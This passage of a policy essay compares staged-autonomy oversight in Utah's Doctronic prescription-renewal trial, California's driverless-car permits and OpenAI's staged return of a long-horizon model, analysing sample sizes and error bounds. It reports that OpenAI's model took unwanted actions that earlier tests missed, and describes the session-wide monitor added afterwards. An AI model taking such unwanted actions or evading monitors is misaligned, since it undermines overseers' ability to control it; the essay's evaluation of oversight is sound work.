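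### What 250 patients can show

The first phase covers 250 patients in total, not 250 for each class of drug. If doctors found no wrong decisions among them, the system's error rate would probably be below about 1.2 per cent. At a rate of 1.2 per cent, 12 of the next 1,000 patients would get a wrong decision, and a doctor would discover it only afterwards. A wrong decision about vitamin D would hardly matter, but a patient who should have stopped taking apixaban could bleed dangerously before anybody reviewed the case.

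The list has at least nine classes of drug, so the evidence for any one class is even weaker. If the 250 patients were spread evenly over nine classes, each would have about 28, and finding no errors in one class would be compatible with an error rate of up to 10 per cent. Medicine judges each task separately, which would suggest reviewing 250 patients per class. That could lower the upper bound to 1.2 per cent for each class, which still seems too high for blood thinners. Utah could keep blood thinners under advance review for longer and relax the review of vitamins sooner.

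The fairest comparison is with the error rate of ordinary renewals, since doctors make mistakes too. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, a system that checks for side effects every time might do better than current practice even if it makes some errors. The planned reviews won't show whether it does, because they measure how often doctors agree with the system and don't compare its patients' outcomes with those of patients who renew in the usual way.

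The agreement also sets no pass mark for any of the measures it lists, which include how often the system approves a request and how often a doctor agrees with it. As written, it ends advance review after 250 patients, whatever the doctors have found, unless the state intervenes. The approval rate is a particularly poor measure of safety, since a system that approved every request would score 100 per cent.

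Doctronic offered earlier evidence from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. But Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study, and deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still suitable.

### What has happened since

The trial has moved slowly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status note online in June 2026, that the system had been live for about three months and was still in the first phase. Unless the state had extended that phase, Doctronic had handled fewer than 250 patients. At that pace, the next 1,000 would take at least a year. The agreement runs for only 12 months from its signing in October 2025, though the state can extend it once by up to a year.

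Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is weak evidence that the system is safe, because a clinician had to authorise every renewal. The cases in which the system and a doctor disagreed are more informative. Doctronic rated the risk in these as none, minor, or minor to moderate, but the status note does not give the number of disagreements. Outside testers found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, and said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

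Some of the strongest criticism came from doctors. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office about the trial, complaining that it had learned of the agreement so late. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

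In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records. The memo weighs the benefits of access against the information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. A laboratory result, for example, might show that a drug is no longer safe, or that a patient the system would have referred to a doctor can safely continue. Utah has also signed an agreement with another company, Legion Health.

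### OpenAI's pause and staged return

Developers can apply stages to their own systems, without a regulator. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the company describes how it paused internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, because the model had taken unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI then restored access in steps:

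1. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
2. It trained the model further, partly to remember instructions better during long sessions.
3. It added a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Users can also inspect a session more easily.
4. It replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place.
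5. It gave limited access back to staff and kept monitoring the model.

In the replays, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged every one they missed to be low severity. But OpenAI gives no catch rate, and it notes that the model does not always repeat the same actions in a replay. The replays are also a favourable test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to those kinds of failure.

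OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it began to restore access. Without the number of sessions, people outside the company cannot calculate what failure rate this supports. OpenAI also says it made the first safeguards deliberately conservative and has since adjusted them to interrupt less often, so part of this record comes from a stricter monitor than the one now in use.

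### Promotion, withdrawal and software updates

| | California | Utah and Doctronic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The DMV | The state's AI office, with the licensing division | OpenAI |
| What leads to more freedom | Test miles, a safety case and reports of failures | A set number of patients, with no pass mark | New tests, replays and continued monitoring |
| What can end it | Unreasonable risk, false information or a breach of the rules | A breach that Doctronic fails to resolve, or either side's decision to end the agreement | Unwanted actions during use |
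| Whether a software update restarts the process | Only if it makes a listed change, such as a new area or a much higher speed | No clause requires it | The published account gives no rule |

The DMV is the most independent judge of the three. Utah's AI office must both protect the public and foster innovation, so a successful trial would help it meet one of its goals. OpenAI decided for itself when its model was ready, and it benefits directly from using the model. Its staff may well have understood the failures better than any outsider could, but no outside body had to approve the fixes.

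California's rules are also the clearest about how to reduce a system's autonomy. While it investigates, the DMV can go back one stage or shrink the permitted area, so it has options between a full ban and doing nothing. In Utah, the AI office can demand further safeguards or end the agreement at any time, but the agreement does not specify what level of disagreement with doctors should bring back advance review. Setting that level beforehand would make poor results harder to explain away.

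None of the three has a general rule for software updates. California records the software version when a company registers a test car, but doesn't require a new application for each later version. A company could replace the software that recognises pedestrians and keep its commercial permit, provided it made none of the listed changes. The rules oblige companies to update their software when safety or a change in traffic law requires it. Under Utah's agreement, Doctronic is also expected to update its safety settings and to use clinical outcomes in training, so the system that reaches the third phase may differ from the one doctors checked in the first.

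If each update required another 50,000 test miles, a company might put off fixing a dangerous fault, which is a good reason not to make it restart everything. Doctronic had not finished its first 250 patients after three months, so it would never leave the first phase if it updated its software every quarter and had to start again each time.

A smaller test would be more practical. California already asks for 25,000 miles instead of 50,000 when a company extends an existing permit, and it could ask for something similar after a major change to the driving software. Doctronic could run each new version on its recorded cases and have doctors check the decisions that changed. Doctors could then review the renewals for the next 50 patients before they went out. Finding no errors in those 50 would rule out only an error rate above about 6 per cent, so the review would catch a badly broken update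 but not a slightly worse one.
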